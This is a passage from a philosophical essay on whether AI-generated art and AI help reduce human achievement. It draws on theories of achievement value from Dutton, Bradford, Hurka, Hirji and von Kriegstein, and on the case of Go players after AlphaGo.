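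If the picture is more like the engineered recording, the praise should go to the people who built Midjourney or to users who are good at getting results from it. Dutton imagined listeners one day admiring a record company's "marvellous tempo-engineering", and said he would not object. But a sound engineer knows how turning the knob will change a run of notes, whereas programmers often cannot foresee the pictures their systems produce, as Pearson and colleagues stress. Midjourney's developers can therefore take credit for a program that makes graceful pictures, though they have a much weaker claim to the grace of Allen's picture.

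Collaboration fits Allen's case best, since he chose, revised and edited. Cross compares such cases with film directors and with the artist Jeff Koons, who has assistants make his works and calls himself the "idea person". The comparison is imperfect, because a studio assistant is an agent and Midjourney may not be one. Nobody can tell from the picture alone which words of praise apply, because two people could present the same witty image when one had worked on the joke for an afternoon and the other had never noticed it. How much credit each of them deserves is a separate question.

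A generated cartoon can certainly look like the work of a witty person, and somebody might object that "witty" describes how a picture appears to have been made, not how it was made. The cartoon can then be called witty, but only in the sense in which the speeded-up recording still sounds like dazzling playing. Smith would agree that the recording sounds that way, but he takes back his praise of the pianist.

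Sometimes the achievement is what a person does with the system, and the picture only records it. For *Critically Extant* (2022), the artist Sofia Crespo asked an image generator for pictures of endangered and extinct species. Its image of the Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey, did not look like a fish. Cross explains that the internet contains almost no pictures of such animals for a system to learn from. The image is useless as a drawing of a gudgeon, but it demonstrates well how little attention people have paid to the species. Cross compares images like these to photographs of a piece of performance art. They fit Dutton's theory because Crespo did something that viewers can understand and judge.

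### The comparison with photography

Dutton conceded that technologies such as airbrushes, electric stage lighting and sound synthesizers keep changing what counts as achievement in art, but he held that none of them had made achievement irrelevant. Photography is a harder test because it took over faithful depiction, which had been central to painting. According to *Advances in Art* (2026), faithful depiction was the measure of artistic achievement for most of recorded history, until the camera changed that.

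Dutton's claim passes this test fairly well. Once cameras existed, a good likeness was no longer evidence of a skilled hand, but people still cared about what photographers did. In *On the virtues of effort*, Edwin Mares, a philosopher and amateur bird photographer, describes standing in a puddle for nearly an hour because the owl he wanted to photograph had its eyes shut. A friend pointed out that he could have got a very similar picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Mares replies that people can see the talent in a good bird photograph and admire the effort of taking it. He uses AI to sharpen his pictures and remove noise, and regards that as using a tool. He thinks someone who types a request for a picture of an owl, by contrast, has let the machine do the work.

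Photography also did not reduce the achievement of earlier painters. Dutton measures an achievement against the limits the artist worked under, and a portrait painter in 1500 had no camera. By 1900, a portrait painter would have impressed fewer people with a likeness alone. Image generators may likewise change what new illustrators have to do to impress people.

Cross doubts that the comparison with photography is exact. A photographer can in principle know what a filter will do to a picture, while a person typing a description cannot know exactly which image will appear. This difference seems less important in Mares's photography of an owl, because he could not control when it would open its eyes and part of his skill lay in being ready. Picking one image from several hundred may take similar judgement.

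In *The Reluctant Philosopher*, the painter Deborah Scott (2026) argues that there is a bigger difference: photography challenged painters as recorders of what things look like, whereas AI challenges them over authorship and meaning. Painters who gave up competing with the camera could turn to invention and style. Image generators can now produce at least the appearance of both, so it is less obvious where painters should turn next. That does not show that they have nowhere to go, since no painter in 1840, soon after the first practical cameras, could have described Impressionism.

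### Whether a machine can perform

Dutton wrote about human performances, but his account could extend to machines if they too could do something in the relevant sense. Philosophers mostly approach this question by asking whether AI can be creative. Berys Gaut imagined someone who knocks over some paints, which happen to form a beautiful picture on a canvas. That person has not been creative, and many philosophers have concluded that creativity requires conscious intention.

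Pearson and colleagues disagree. They define creativity as the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and in a goal-directed way. On their view, a person's intentions are good evidence of this ability, but a black box that kept producing masterpieces would also be creative. The definition easily excludes the spilled paint, which is a single accident. They also support it by showing that the phrase "creative AI" has become more common in books and news. This is weak evidence because, as they admit, some of those writers may be denying that creative AI exists.

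Evolution is also creative under this theory. Few people would say that evolution deserves esteem for designing the eye, so a machine could be creative in this sense without having achieved anything in Dutton's sense. In a note, Dutton reports Walton's related point about effort. A believer may see God's hand in the Grand Canyon, but making it would hardly be an achievement for a being who can do anything.

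Others put more weight on agency. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, grants that rules do not prevent creativity, since human artists often work within strict ones. But she argues that creating within rules takes an agent, and that the rules of generative AI only model some of what agents do. Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, examines Gaut's further requirement that a creative process show "flair", and concludes that AI could meet it if skill without understanding is enough. Helliwell is looking for a way to recognise creative processes in things that are not agents, whereas Thomson-Jones denies that such processes are creative. The two views may still be closer than they seem, since neither treats AI as an agent, and so neither would make it a performer whom Smith could admire.

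Whether the results are art is equally disputed. Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, argues that a painting without intention is not art, because art connects people with another mind that has deliberately created meaning. He expects moderately expert judges to rank an AI's imitation of Titian or Vivaldi as highly as the real thing, but does not think this would make it art. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that current definitions of art cover some AI images, and that it makes more sense to call the popular ones bad art than to deny that they are art. Matravers's argument is strongest for images that nobody meant anything by, and has little force against Crespo's fish, because Crespo meant something by them.

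*Artificial Creativity and the Incomplete Aesthetic Experience* (2024) argues for a milder version of the view that machine-made work lacks something. It claims that AI works give people an incomplete aesthetic experience and so have less aesthetic value than human ones. A common objection to generated music, described in the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, is that a piece may seem expressive without truly expressing anything.

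Music can be expressive in two senses. It can sound sad in the way a weeping willow looks sad, and generated music can clearly do that. It can also express somebody's sadness, which requires a person who is sad, or at least one who chose the music to convey sadness. Human composers often write music for feelings they do not have at the time. When Schubert wrote the child's minor ninths in "Erlkönig", he decided how a terrified child should sound. A song that a machine generated without anyone's guidance would involve no such decision unless the machine itself could make one.

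## What makes an achievement valuable

Dutton held that people who admire a work of art are partly admiring what somebody did. This does not explain why doing something difficult is good apart from its results, or what makes one achievement greater than another. Philosophers paid little attention to either question until recently. In 1968 Roderick Chisholm listed the things that Western philosophers had thought good in themselves. The list included pleasure, knowledge, justice and beauty but not achievement, as von Kriegstein (2016) notes in *Review of Gwen Bradford*.

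### Bradford on effort

Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) contains the most detailed theory of achievement so far. In a short summary for *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that ends in a product. The product may be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, as when somebody plays a piece of music.

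The process has to be competent because luck is not enough. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) describes a woman who stumbles on the cure for cancer without realising it. Her discovery has enormous instrumental value, but she has not achieved anything great. Bradford calls the missing element competent causation, which means having enough justified true beliefs about how your actions bring about the result. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and building a robot requires more beliefs than tying a shoe does.

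Bradford defines difficulty in terms of effort, and always relative to a person. Tying shoelaces is easy for most people but difficult for someone who has just lost a hand. Difficulty is also different from complexity. A conversation in your native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock over your head for a couple of minutes is simple but difficult. Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a very long stretch of nearly effortless work would count as more difficult than an hour of extreme exertion.

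Bradford uses the example of Mount Everest to argue that an achievement can be worth more than its product. A climber and a helicopter passenger can reach the same summit, and standing there is worth little in itself, so if only the product mattered, the climb would be wasted effort. Even if the climb itself counts as the product, explaining why it is so good requires mentioning the strength or tenacity it took, and Bradford thinks this amounts to saying that it was difficult.

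Her other main example compares two novelists whose books are equally good. Smith has the usual frustrations and some enjoyable, productive spells. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog while writing, struggles with his mental health and finds the work agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more. Since the books are equally good, she concludes that the extra value comes from the difficulty.

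To explain how difficulty could be good, Bradford turns to perfectionism, the view that developing and using characteristic human capacities is good in itself. One such capacity is reason, which people use when they bring something about competently. Bradford adds the will, which people use whenever they make an effort. An achievement unites the two in a single process, which she thinks gives it further value. The use of reason and will, together with their unity, makes up what she calls essential value, the final value that every achievement has simply because it is an achievement. The overall value also depends on the product, rising if the product is good and falling if it is bad. An art theft can therefore be a real achievement, with some essential value to weigh against the harm.

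The theory is egalitarian. Hirji points out that a child's solution to a simple equation might have as much essential value as a brilliant mathematician's new proof if they tried equally hard. The theory also assumes that the will is a capacity worth exercising for its own sake. Von Kriegstein suspects that some readers will agree only because they are thinking of the will to do what is right, whereas Bradford means sheer exertion, which is closer to Nietzsche's will to power.

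Bradford treats effort as too basic to define. Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, defines it as the use of a person's own mental or physical resources. He imagines two equally gifted pupils, Billy and Liz, who both score 90 per cent on a 15-minute maths test. Billy loves maths and works eagerly. Liz keeps thinking about a novel she is reading and is exhausted by the end. Von Kriegstein thinks they put the same effort into the maths, but Liz also had to resist thinking about the novel. A writer so absorbed that the work feels effortless may therefore be making a great effort.

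People can measure effort by the amount of resources someone uses or by the share of that person's total resources. A billionaire who gives $31 million to a political campaign, 1 per cent of his fortune, gives far more money than a man who donates $2,500, but a much smaller share if the $2,500 is half of everything the man owns. Von Kriegstein argues that the share matters more to an achievement. This would explain why swimming 1,000 metres is more of an achievement for an eight-year-old than for the Olympic champion Michael Phelps, even if Phelps uses just as much energy.

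### Hurka on plans, Keller on goals

Thomas Hurka, who defended perfectionism two decades before Bradford's book, puts more weight on reason. He values goals that reach far beyond the present and take many connected steps, provided the person has good reason to expect the steps to work. A novelist, for example, chooses a word to suit a sentence, the sentence to suit a scene, and the scene to suit a plot that will not be finished for two years. Complex plans are harder to carry out, and Hurka values this kind of difficulty. The final goal can be trivial, as it is in games, which Hurka discusses in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas' *Games and the Good*.

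Hurka also holds that an achievement is worth more than the competence and success that make it up. In a lecture that the University of Oxford (2024) put online, he compares achievement with knowledge. A belief can be well supported by the evidence but false, or true by luck. Knowledge is better than the sum of justification and truth because it properly connects them, and achievement connects competence and success in the same way. Suppose that one gardener plans carefully and loses everything to hail, while the neighbour's neglected seeds thrive. One gardener was competent and the other succeeded, but neither achieved anything, because the success did not come from the competence.

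Success poses a problem for perfectionists, however. In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein imagines two equally outstanding women who apply to the same university in successive years. The university accepts the first but rejects the second, only because it has reserved unusually many places for rowers that year. They used their capacities equally well, so if all the value lies in using them, the successful applicant is no better off in this respect.

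Bradford and another perfectionist, George Sher, reply that these capacities have built-in goals, so using them successfully means reaching the goal. Von Kriegstein answers that the second woman pursued the goal just as well as the first. Hurka's comparison with knowledge does make success count, but it relies on a claim about how goods combine, which perfectionism alone does not supply. A strict perfectionist could instead accept that success adds nothing, but that is hard to believe.

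Simon Keller argues that reaching your own goals makes your life go better in one respect, even if the goals are irrational, immoral or self-destructive, and that the benefit is larger when the goal took more effort. On his view, a runner with one leg gains more from finishing a marathon than a runner with two. Keller is writing about what is good for the person, whereas Bradford asks what makes the achievement itself valuable.

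The three theories differ on feats that are hard but useless. Suppose somebody trains for a year to hold a heavy rock overhead for ten minutes, which helps nobody. Bradford would find considerable essential value in this because of the effort. Hurka would find less, because the feat takes little planning beyond a training schedule. Keller would say it was good for the person if that was what the person wanted. All three could still deny that the year was well spent. Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, make the value of the output one of four variables that affect an achievement's value, so they would rate the same year of effort more highly if it had produced a vaccine.

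### Hirji's two poets

Hirji thinks Bradford is right to reject the view that only the product matters, but goes too far the other way. Hirji's main example comes from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*. William and Judith are brother and sister in Elizabethan England, equally gifted and passionate about writing. William goes to grammar school and then to London, where he can spend his time on poetry and the theatre. Judith's family keep her busy with housework, discourage her from writing and marry her off young against her will. She learns what she can from her brother's books and scribbles sonnets on scraps of paper. William writes some of the classics of Western literature, while Judith's sonnets are middling.

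Judith faced more difficulty, so on Bradford's theory her achievement has more essential value than William's. Her achievement even has more of this value than it would have had if she had been free to write and produced much better poems. Hirji finds this especially strange in a perfectionist theory, because Judith never had the chance to develop her talent.

Bradford replied, in conversation with Hirji, that people's intuitions are not a reliable guide to essential value. People may be responding to the overall value of what William did, which is greater because his poems have delighted readers for centuries. Bradford could also say that it is remarkable that Judith wrote anything at all, and that anyone who ranks her below William is forgetting what she had to overcome.

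Hirji then changes the story so that brother and sister make the same effort. William's goes into revising lines until they satisfy him. Much of Judith's goes into finding an hour to write and persuading herself that poetry is not a silly distraction for a woman in her position. Their achievements seem different in kind, his creative and hers largely psychological, but a theory that counts only effort cannot distinguish them. This version of the objection is stronger, because Bradford's replies are about which poet achieved more, not what each achieved. It also makes the example of the two novelists less convincing, since losing a dog is not part of writing a novel.

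On Hirji's own theory, an achievement is still a competent process that ends in a product, but it need not be difficult. It must instead test the limit of one of the person's capacities. The capacities she suggests are practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and probably the will. People can use some of these fully only by making a good product, as a poet uses creativity fully only by writing good poems. Judith therefore achieved a great deal through her will and much less through her creativity.

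Hirji measures an achievement against the person's own limits. She compares two songwriters, Taylor, who is very talented, and Katy, who is not. If both work equally hard and write the best songs they can, their achievements are equal, and Bradford would agree. But suppose Taylor has a concussion, struggles with headaches and poor memory, and manages only songs as mediocre as Katy's. Bradford would say that Taylor achieves more than Katy because her songs take more effort. Hirji would say that Taylor achieves more through her will but less as a songwriter.

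Hirji's theory gives no overall ranking of William and Judith. That seems acceptable, since most people who hear the story probably want to say both that Judith did something extraordinary and that her circumstances deprived her of something. The list of capacities is a bigger problem. Perfectionists have long had trouble excluding abilities that nobody values, and von Kriegstein mentions the philosopher Philip Kitcher's example of producing elaborate sweat stains. The more capacities Hirji allows, the harder it is to explain why producing sweat stains should not count.

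### The effortless violinist

Bradford's theory also has trouble at the other extreme, with people who do very difficult things easily. If the violinist Jascha Heifetz easily gives a flawless performance of Paganini's caprices, Bradford says that the performance is not an achievement for him, because it took him no great effort. She adds that it is an achievement in a looser sense, relative to talented violinists in general, who would find the pieces difficult. In *On Being Difficult*, von Kriegstein (2019) objects that none of those other violinists was playing, so if Heifetz didn't achieve anything, nobody did.

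A defender of Bradford might say that Heifetz's real achievement was the years of practice. Hirji describes a violinist who has done all the practice but injures his wrist just before the concert, and so achieves less than if he had played. She thinks a violinist could be proud of how easily he plays, because it shows how far he has developed his skill.

Von Kriegstein had earlier suggested a different explanation of why effortless success impresses people. He thinks students who admire a classmate for doing well without working are admiring the classmate's ability, not an achievement. This is plausible for students but less so for Heifetz, because the injured violinist still has all his ability and yet something is missing.

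In the 2019 paper von Kriegstein concludes that effort is only half of what makes achievements great. The footballer Lionel Messi worked very hard to become as good as he is, but somewhere in the lower leagues there must be a mediocre player who worked just as hard. Messi has achieved more than that player, partly because the things he does on the pitch are more difficult. Von Kriegstein therefore distinguishes two ideas:

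- An activity is *hard* for a person if it takes that person intense effort.
- An activity is *difficult* if an adult with average abilities would probably fail at it.

Carrying your furniture downstairs is hard, in that it takes effort, but it is not difficult. Hitting two home runs in a softball game is difficult, even for a player who tries no harder than usual. The greatest achievements are both hard and difficult. On this account, Heifetz's performance is still an achievement, though a lesser one than an equally extraordinary performance that also took enormous effort. Winning the lottery is also difficult in this sense, but it is not an achievement because nobody does it competently.

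Advantages other than talent complicate the account. The average adult could not buy a very expensive car, but a rich child who buys one has not done anything difficult. Von Kriegstein therefore suggests asking whether the average adult would succeed with the same amount of money. But if we also gave the average adult Heifetz's skill, the caprices would not count as difficult either. So he needs to distinguish internal endowments, such as talent, from external ones, such as wealth, and he admits that he has not worked out the distinction. Hirji raises the same problem with the example of William, whose success came from both his talent and his opportunities. She also finds it odd that losing a leg should make a runner's mile a greater achievement because it is harder, while the same mile counts for less because the average adult could run it.

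### Obstacles people choose

If all effort counts, a novelist could make a novel a greater achievement by writing it in thick gloves. By the same reasoning, a friend could have made Jones's achievement greater by stealing his dog sooner, because that would have added to the effort his work took.

Von Kriegstein deals with such cases by excluding wasted effort, which he defines as effort that the person believes does not improve the chance of success. In his example, Ahmed works by trial and error, and his failed attempts count towards his achievement because he thought they might work. If he keeps going with a method after deciding it is hopeless, the extra effort adds nothing. A novelist who knows that the gloves don't help is wasting effort in the same way.

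Wearing oven gloves could be part of the goal, though. Someone who sets out to write a novel in them would be giving up by taking them off. Climbing Everest can be understood the same way. Walking up is wasted effort for someone who only wants to be at the top and could have flown, but not for someone who wants to climb the mountain.

This reply defends the value of the climber's achievement, but it also defends that of the novelist who writes in gloves. Hirji's theory gives a reason to rank them differently. Most of the difficulty of Everest is part of climbing, and it requires endurance, technical skill and judgement. The rules of a sonnet are also obstacles that the poet has chosen, and fitting a thought into fourteen rhymed lines tests the poet's ear and invention. Writing a novel in gloves mainly requires patience.

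### Three ways to produce a sonnet

Poets today can choose an obstacle of this kind by writing without AI. Suppose three people who are not professional poets each produce a sonnet for a friend's wedding, and the sonnets are equally good. The first person writes the sonnet unaided. The second writes a draft, then accepts some of a chatbot's suggestions and rejects others. The third types a one-sentence request and uses whatever the chatbot returns.

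| Theory | Written unaided | Revised with AI | Requested in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradford | An achievement if it took enough intense effort | A smaller one if the AI saved effort | Not an achievement, because it took almost no effort |
| Hurka | Valuable for the many choices that fit together | Valuable for the choices the poet made and understood | Worth very little, because a single step reached the goal |
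| Hirji | A creative achievement if it is near the poet's best | A creative achievement if revising stretched the poet's creativity | Not an achievement |
| Keller | Good for a poet who wanted to write it, and better for the effort | As good if it took as much effort, unless the goal was to do it alone | Slightly good for someone who wanted a sonnet, but a failure for someone who wanted to write one |
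| von Kriegstein | Greatest if it took great effort and most adults would have failed | Smaller if most adults would succeed with the same help | Neither hard nor difficult |

The theories differ most over the sonnet revised with AI. On Bradford's theory, help that saves effort always removes some essential value. On Hirji's, help can make an achievement greater. Judith would have achieved more as a poet with William's schooling, and perhaps also with a critic who told her which lines were weak. A chatbot could be that critic for the wedding poet, or it could write the good lines itself, in which case the poem would depend less on the poet's creativity. On von Kriegstein's theory, much depends on whether a chatbot is more like money or talent. It seems more like money, since anyone with a subscription has the same help.

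The person who typed the request knew that asking would probably produce a sonnet, but knew almost nothing about how the program produced the words. The program may not have achieved anything either. In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan makes this argument about AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Playing well is not difficult for AlphaGo in any obvious sense, and the program probably lacks the beliefs and reasons needed to cause a result competently.

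Bradford, Hurka, Hirji and Keller all assess an unaided writer's achievement by the writer's own effort, plans, capacities or goals. A chatbot that can produce an equally good sonnet in seconds does not by itself change any of these, just as Phelps's ease in the water does not make the eight-year-old's 1,000-metre swim less of an achievement. Von Kriegstein does compare the poet with others, but with average adults, not machines.

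Dunkle, the exception, argues in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* that an achievement is difficult if other people would have to work hard to compete with it, however hard the achiever worked. This makes Heifetz's performance a great achievement, but it also counts lucky successes as achievements, which Bradford's requirement of competence rules out. On Dunkle's theory, the fact that someone else can easily do what you did can directly reduce its value. Whether the unaided sonnet loses value would then depend on whether somebody with a chatbot counts as competing with the poet.

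## Whether being outperformed by machines devalues human achievement

Professional players of the board game Go have faced machine competition for longer than poets have. In March 2016 Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 world titles, lost 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind. He retired in November 2019. CNN (2019) reported that he had realised he would not be at the top even if he became number one, because there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He thought his one win was probably due to a bug in the program.

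Lee had other reasons to retire, including a dispute over money with the Korean professional league, according to Futurism. But he has kept returning to AI. In 2024 he said that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had vanished, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He told Yeon (2026), in *I Too Lost My Job to AI*, that he had expected to advance the technique of Go or show other players where the game could go next, but after AlphaGo he could only try to understand the machine and follow it. He had learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers, and he said players were now studying with the answer sheet in front of them. He said he would still play the match again, and he considers it an honour to have been the first.

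Karlan suggests three ways to understand Lee's complaint:

- No human can be the greatest Go player of all time any more, and that title was worth something.
- AI help makes achievements too easy to be worth much, or even to count as achievements.
- People stop doing the activity, so they no longer achieve anything in it.

### The loss of first place

Go players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of their games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, reached 5,185. By this formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. This figure is an extrapolation, because only games between machines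 can produce a rating as high as AlphaGo Zero's.

Karlan doubts that being the best was worth much in the first place. If the universe had only five Go players, all of them bad, one would be the greatest of all time, but this would hardly matter. If two superb players played a long series of games and the same one always narrowly won, most of the value would be in the games rather than the winner's record. Even if winning is the whole point for a professional, Lee could have kept beating human opponents, as his successors do.

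Karlan also compares AlphaGo with a fighter jet, which can outpace Usain Bolt without making it less of an achievement to be the fastest human sprinter. The comparison is incomplete, because players can use a program to find mistakes in Lee's games, but nobody can learn from a jet how Bolt should have run. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world number one, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Great games are valuable partly because other players study them, so some famous games may be worth less as models than people had thought. But the mistakes were there before any program could find them, and the games were just as difficult to play as they had seemed.

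Another reply is that thinking matters to people in a way that running does not. Horses outran humans long before cars did, but until recently no animal or machine could play Go at a professional level, and many people took reasoning to be what set humans apart. Karlan answers that perfectionism values capacities that are characteristic of humans, whether or not anyone else has them. If we discovered aliens who could exercise their will just as we do, it would be no less worthwhile for us to develop ours.

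This is convincing about the value of a person's achievements, but people may still have lost part of their idea of what humans are. Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote that the outcome of Lee's match "did not feel like a win for humanity" the way conquering a disease or landing on the moon did. Discovering the aliens might feel much the same. The whole species would have lost standing, and people could mind that a great deal without thinking less of Lee's best games.

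### Whether AI agents are rivals

Karlan also thinks AlphaGo does not belong in the ranking at all, because it is not an agent. Lee was less sure. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which surprised nearly all the commentators. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond, and later said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) mostly sides with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, for winning.

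It is harder to say that the systems of 2026 are not agents. Karlan relied on near-universal agreement that the machine-learning systems of the time lacked most of the capacities needed for agency, and allowed that later ones might have them. ChatGPT, for example, worked alone for hours on the first proof of Crouzeix's conjecture. Work like that normally involves trying an approach, seeing that it fails and choosing another. Competent causation may require justified beliefs, and such a system at least behaves as if it had them. Philosophers who define beliefs by their role in behaviour may say it has them, while those who think belief requires consciousness may say it doesn't. Bradford's theory also requires an intense effort of will, and hours of computing do not obviously count as one.

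So the claim that machines are not rivals now needs an argument, but the conclusion about rank does not depend on that claim. The aliens would be agents by anyone's standard, and their abilities would still not reduce the value of human achievements. The exception is Dunkle's theory, on which a human feat might be worth less if AI agents count as competitors.

People can also achieve something by playing a machine that is much better than they are. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean Player Shin Jinseo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026). He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points after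 299 moves. KataGo had decisively beaten other professionals at the same handicap, and people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success, Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Player Beats AI* (2026) reports. His win doesn't show that he is the better player, but keeping his lead against KataGo was a remarkable feat.

### Whether AI help makes achievement too easy

If a program can teach in months what used to take years, playing well may become less of an achievement. At worst, playing Go would mean memorising what the program recommends. Karlan replies that this assumes people will stop improving when they reach today's standard. A vault that won gymnastics competitions in the 1940s might look childish now, but gymnastics has not become easy, because gymnasts went on to harder vaults. As long as people are well below the limit of human ability, better training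 lets the best of them go further. In competitive games, opponents can train with the same programs, so titles need not become easier to win.

The history of professional Go mostly supports this reply. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a strong program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games.

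Korean players who were doing military service and could not use the programs did not improve significantly, while others with access did, according to a summary of the research in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024). This is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement than timing alone. Lee also thinks the standard has risen. In September 2026 he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jinseo to that between earth and heaven (Jang, 2026, *After AlphaGo, AI Grows More Advanced*).

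It is less clear how much of the improvement is the players' own invention. A move that is new to human Go may still have come from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as a program, and suggests that people may be copying the program's solutions and passing them on. Shin and colleagues argue that players are not merely copying. Both could be true, since a player who copies an opening still has to handle the unfamiliar positions that follow.

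Beheim found that AI changed the openings themselves surprisingly little. The study covers 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and looks mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, then went back to changing at its earlier pace. Professionals were already playing alike without AI, since openings had been least varied in 2012, four years before Lee's match, and became somewhat more varied when the programs arrived.

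The argument about room to improve also has a gap. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie, which shows that Go can be played far better than humans play it, but not that humans could ever play that well. In another study that Bilalić and colleagues summarise, the quality of professional moves rose by about two percentage points within two years of a strong free program's release, then levelled off. The plateau may have been temporary, or players may have been closer to the human limit than Karlan assumes.

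Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that the quality of play mostly rose steadily over four decades. The newest programs, which use neural networks, had not yet made a marked difference to the best players, although the former world champion Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that one of them had changed his style completely. The record age for becoming a grandmaster fell from 15 and a half, set by Bobby Fischer in 1958, to 12 years and 4 months by 2024.

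All this evidence is about training with programs. Getting help from one during a game is different, which is why tournaments forbid it. Like the helicopter passenger on Everest, a player who reads moves off a hidden screen can't claim them as their own achievement, however much room they have to improve.

Lee's remark about the answer sheet is about a different loss. Becoming a top player may be as hard as ever, but more of the work is now understanding moves that a program has already found. On Hurka's theory this work can still be valuable, because fitting those moves into a long plan takes a great deal of reasoning. Hirji's theory supports Lee's complaint more strongly, since a player who spends less time inventing strategies may have fewer chances to test the limits of their creativity.

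### When people stop

Karlan gives more weight to the worry that people will stop doing the activity. The arguments about rank and difficulty do not apply to this worry, because it does not depend on human achievements becoming less valuable. A great game of Go between two people could be worth exactly what it was in 2015, but if nobody plays, there will be no more great games. People might stop because they lose heart, even for bad reasons, or because nobody will pay them to continue.

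Unlike Lee, most professionals did not lose heart. The collection that Beheim used contains 31,559 games between humans from 2016 to mid-2024, or about 3,700 a year. For the eight years before that, Beheim's totals imply at least 3,400 a year. These figures are rough because the collection is a selection of high-level games, but they show no sign of a collapse in the number played. Beheim calls the programs a boon to Go, because Lee's defeat made the game better known and players gained excellent teaching tools.

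Top players can still earn a good living. By August 2023 Shin Jinseo had won more than a billion won (roughly $750,000) in prize money in each of four consecutive years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*. He earned another 250 million won and a car from his match against KataGo. Major human tournaments also continue. In June 2026 Wang Xinghao beat Korea's third-ranked player in the deciding game of the LG Cup final (Star News Korea, 2026). The benefits may not reach everyone, though. Lee has said that AI widened the gap between the top players and the rest because the best players make better use of it, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026).

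Chess players have had longer to adjust, since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Karlan points out that in 2020 more people than ever were signing up to the largest chess website, and that grandmasters still compete for large prizes. Lockdowns probably explain part of that surge, because they helped many indoor hobbies. Even so, more than twenty years of losing to computers had clearly not put people off. Many players have also taken up faster forms of chess, which offer new challenges when the slow game produces too many draws.

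### Why games may be a poor guide

Chess and Go have an advantage over most occupations because spectators and sponsors pay to see people play, which a stronger program cannot supply. Danaher and Nyholm describe Lee's 18 titles as largely neutral in value, meaning that his winning them made the world neither better nor worse, although they showed excellences that deserve praise. Most employers, however, want a product or service, and if a machine supplies it more cheaply, they have little reason to keep paying people, however admirable those people's skill is. Biology departments, for instance, have less reason to employ experts in predicting the shapes of proteins now that the program AlphaFold can do it.

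People could still practise such skills as a hobby, as many chess players do. But most hobbyists would not have ten years to work full-time on one problem, or colleagues who depend on the answer. They also can't always exclude machines. A tournament can ban computers because its rules define what counts as winning, but a proof is correct whether a person or a machine produced it.

Games also differ from research because one player's win doesn't leave less for others to achieve. Other Go players had as many games to win after AlphaGo beat Lee as before. Once somebody has proved Crouzeix's conjecture, however, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Other mathematicians can look for a better proof or turn to another problem, but if machines usually make discoveries first, fewer will be left for people to make. Novels fall in between, since an AI novel does not stop anyone from writing another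 but may draw away readers who only want a good story.

Go was partly like research, because players were also trying to find out how best to play. Tournaments have preserved competition between humans, but they could not preserve what Lee said he had lost, the chance to show everyone else how the game should develop.

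## Who earns credit when people and machines share the work

Go tournaments bar players from using programs, so a win clearly belongs to the player. Most other work has no such rule, and people increasingly produce things together with machines. Danaher and Nyholm fear that people may then contribute too little to a valuable product for it to count as a human achievement. They call this an achievement gap and see it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

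### Four variables

Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four variables:

- the value of the output;
- the agent's causal contribution, which must be significant and not just lucky;
- the cost of the agent's commitment, in effort, time, attention or stress;
- the voluntariness of what the agent did.

Danaher and Nyholm take the requirement about luck from Bradford. They count past sacrifice as part of an achievement's cost, along with effort on the day. A professional marathon runner may suffer less in a race than a first-timer, but has given up years to training. Like von Kriegstein, Danaher and Nyholm give no credit for pointless effort, and they allow for great achievements that took little effort or sacrifice, such as an opera that came easily to Mozart. Voluntariness isn't strictly necessary either, since someone who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.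 The four variables have no fixed weights, and people have to consider them together.

When a machine takes over part of a job, the people who do the rest may direct it, maintain it, or follow its instructions. In a car factory, engineers may design a car for the machines to build, mechanics may maintain the machines, or workers may assemble a car by following instructions from the program that designed it.

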